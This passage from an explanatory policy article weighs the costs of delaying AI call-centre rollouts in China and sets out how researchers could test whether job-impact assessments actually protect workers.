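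Keeping the 304 surplus workers of the fast rollout on full pay for six months would cost nearly 12.8 million yuan, less than half the 28 million yuan cost of delay. Delay may therefore not be the cheapest way to protect workers. The comparison makes the fast rollout look better than it is, because some of the 304 would still be out of work after six months and the slow rollout saves some spending on the AI system. The 28 million yuan also pays for useful work, since the agents are answering calls. If they would otherwise be unemployed, society loses much less from the delay than the company does.

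Delaying AI across the whole economy would be more serious, because it would weaken the growth that is supposed to create new jobs. In a July column, *拥抱人工智能，必须投资于人* (2026), Cai estimates that China needs growth of about 4.4 to 4.8 per cent a year over the next five years to stay on course for its 2035 goals. For decades, much of China's productivity growth came from people moving from farms to city jobs, but fewer are left to move. Cai hopes AI can replace that source of growth. Selena Guo, an analyst at the consultancy China Policy, told Reuters that AI is "simultaneously a driver of the disruption and the proposed solution", according to The Manila Times.

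The gains from AI may come slowly at first. Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, found companies whose AI worked well for tasks such as screening job applications but made little difference to the business as a whole, partly because employees had to check its answers. A three-month delay might therefore do a company little harm at first, but the harm would appear later because the company would also take longer to learn to use the system properly.

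Preparing staff for AI can recoup its cost. China Youth Daily reports that in OECD surveys, 89 per cent of employees at companies that trained staff when introducing AI thought it had raised productivity, compared with 69 per cent at companies that hadn't. Companies that train people may simply be better managed, and the surveys recorded employees' opinions rather than measured output. Still, an assessment that prompted the call centre to train its agents early would not necessarily burden it.

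### What would count as success?

The most basic evidence would be the assessments themselves. If cities published them, outsiders could see how many jobs each applicant expected to lose, who had checked the figure, and what officials asked for in response. A national total of completed assessments would show only that officials were following the procedure. It would be a bad sign if a hundred assessments all rated the risk as low, especially if staff numbers later fell sharply.

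Changes to projects would be better evidence, such as a timetable that a city lengthened, a fleet it made smaller or training that began before the rollout, along with the projects it refused. Refusals are easy to count, but the count leaves out applicants who improve their plans before applying and can include projects that failed for other reasons. A company that had always planned a two-year rollout could also apply for a six-month one so that officials could claim a success by lengthening it. Earlier drafts of the project plan would help to expose this.

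Neither kind of evidence shows what happened to the workers. To find out, researchers would have to compare assessed projects with similar unassessed ones. Comparing all assessed projects with all unassessed ones would be misleading, because officials are supposed to assess the projects that threaten the most jobs. If assessed projects lost 400 posts each and unassessed ones lost 20, the assessments would appear to have caused the larger losses.

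Differences between places could provide a fairer test. If one province started its assessments in 2027 and a neighbouring one in 2028, researchers could compare call centres of similar size that installed similar systems between those dates. If a city set a threshold of 200 posts, researchers could compare projects just above and just below it, as long as companies hadn't split projects to stay under the limit. The two groups would also need to use AI to a similar extent. In their research review, Li and Wang stress that AI's effects depend on whether firms actually adopt it, how they reorganise, and what skills their workers have.

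Researchers should measure more than the number of posts a company keeps. An assessment could succeed even if all 450 posts disappeared, as long as the agents found decent work sooner than they would have without it. Researchers would need to track each person's employment and pay, including agency staff, and count how many graduates the company hired. The national unemployment rate would be almost useless here, because a few dozen projects can't change it noticeably.

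They would also have to wait, because early job gains may not last. Stephen G. cites a 2023 study in which employment was higher when companies received government subsidies, but the gain had reversed a year later. A call centre could similarly keep its agents only until officials stopped checking. If the first assessed projects start in 2027, take two years to roll out and need another year of follow-up, solid results won't be available before about 2030. The comparison will also be impossible unless someone records each company's workers, and their contracts and pay, before it introduces the AI system.
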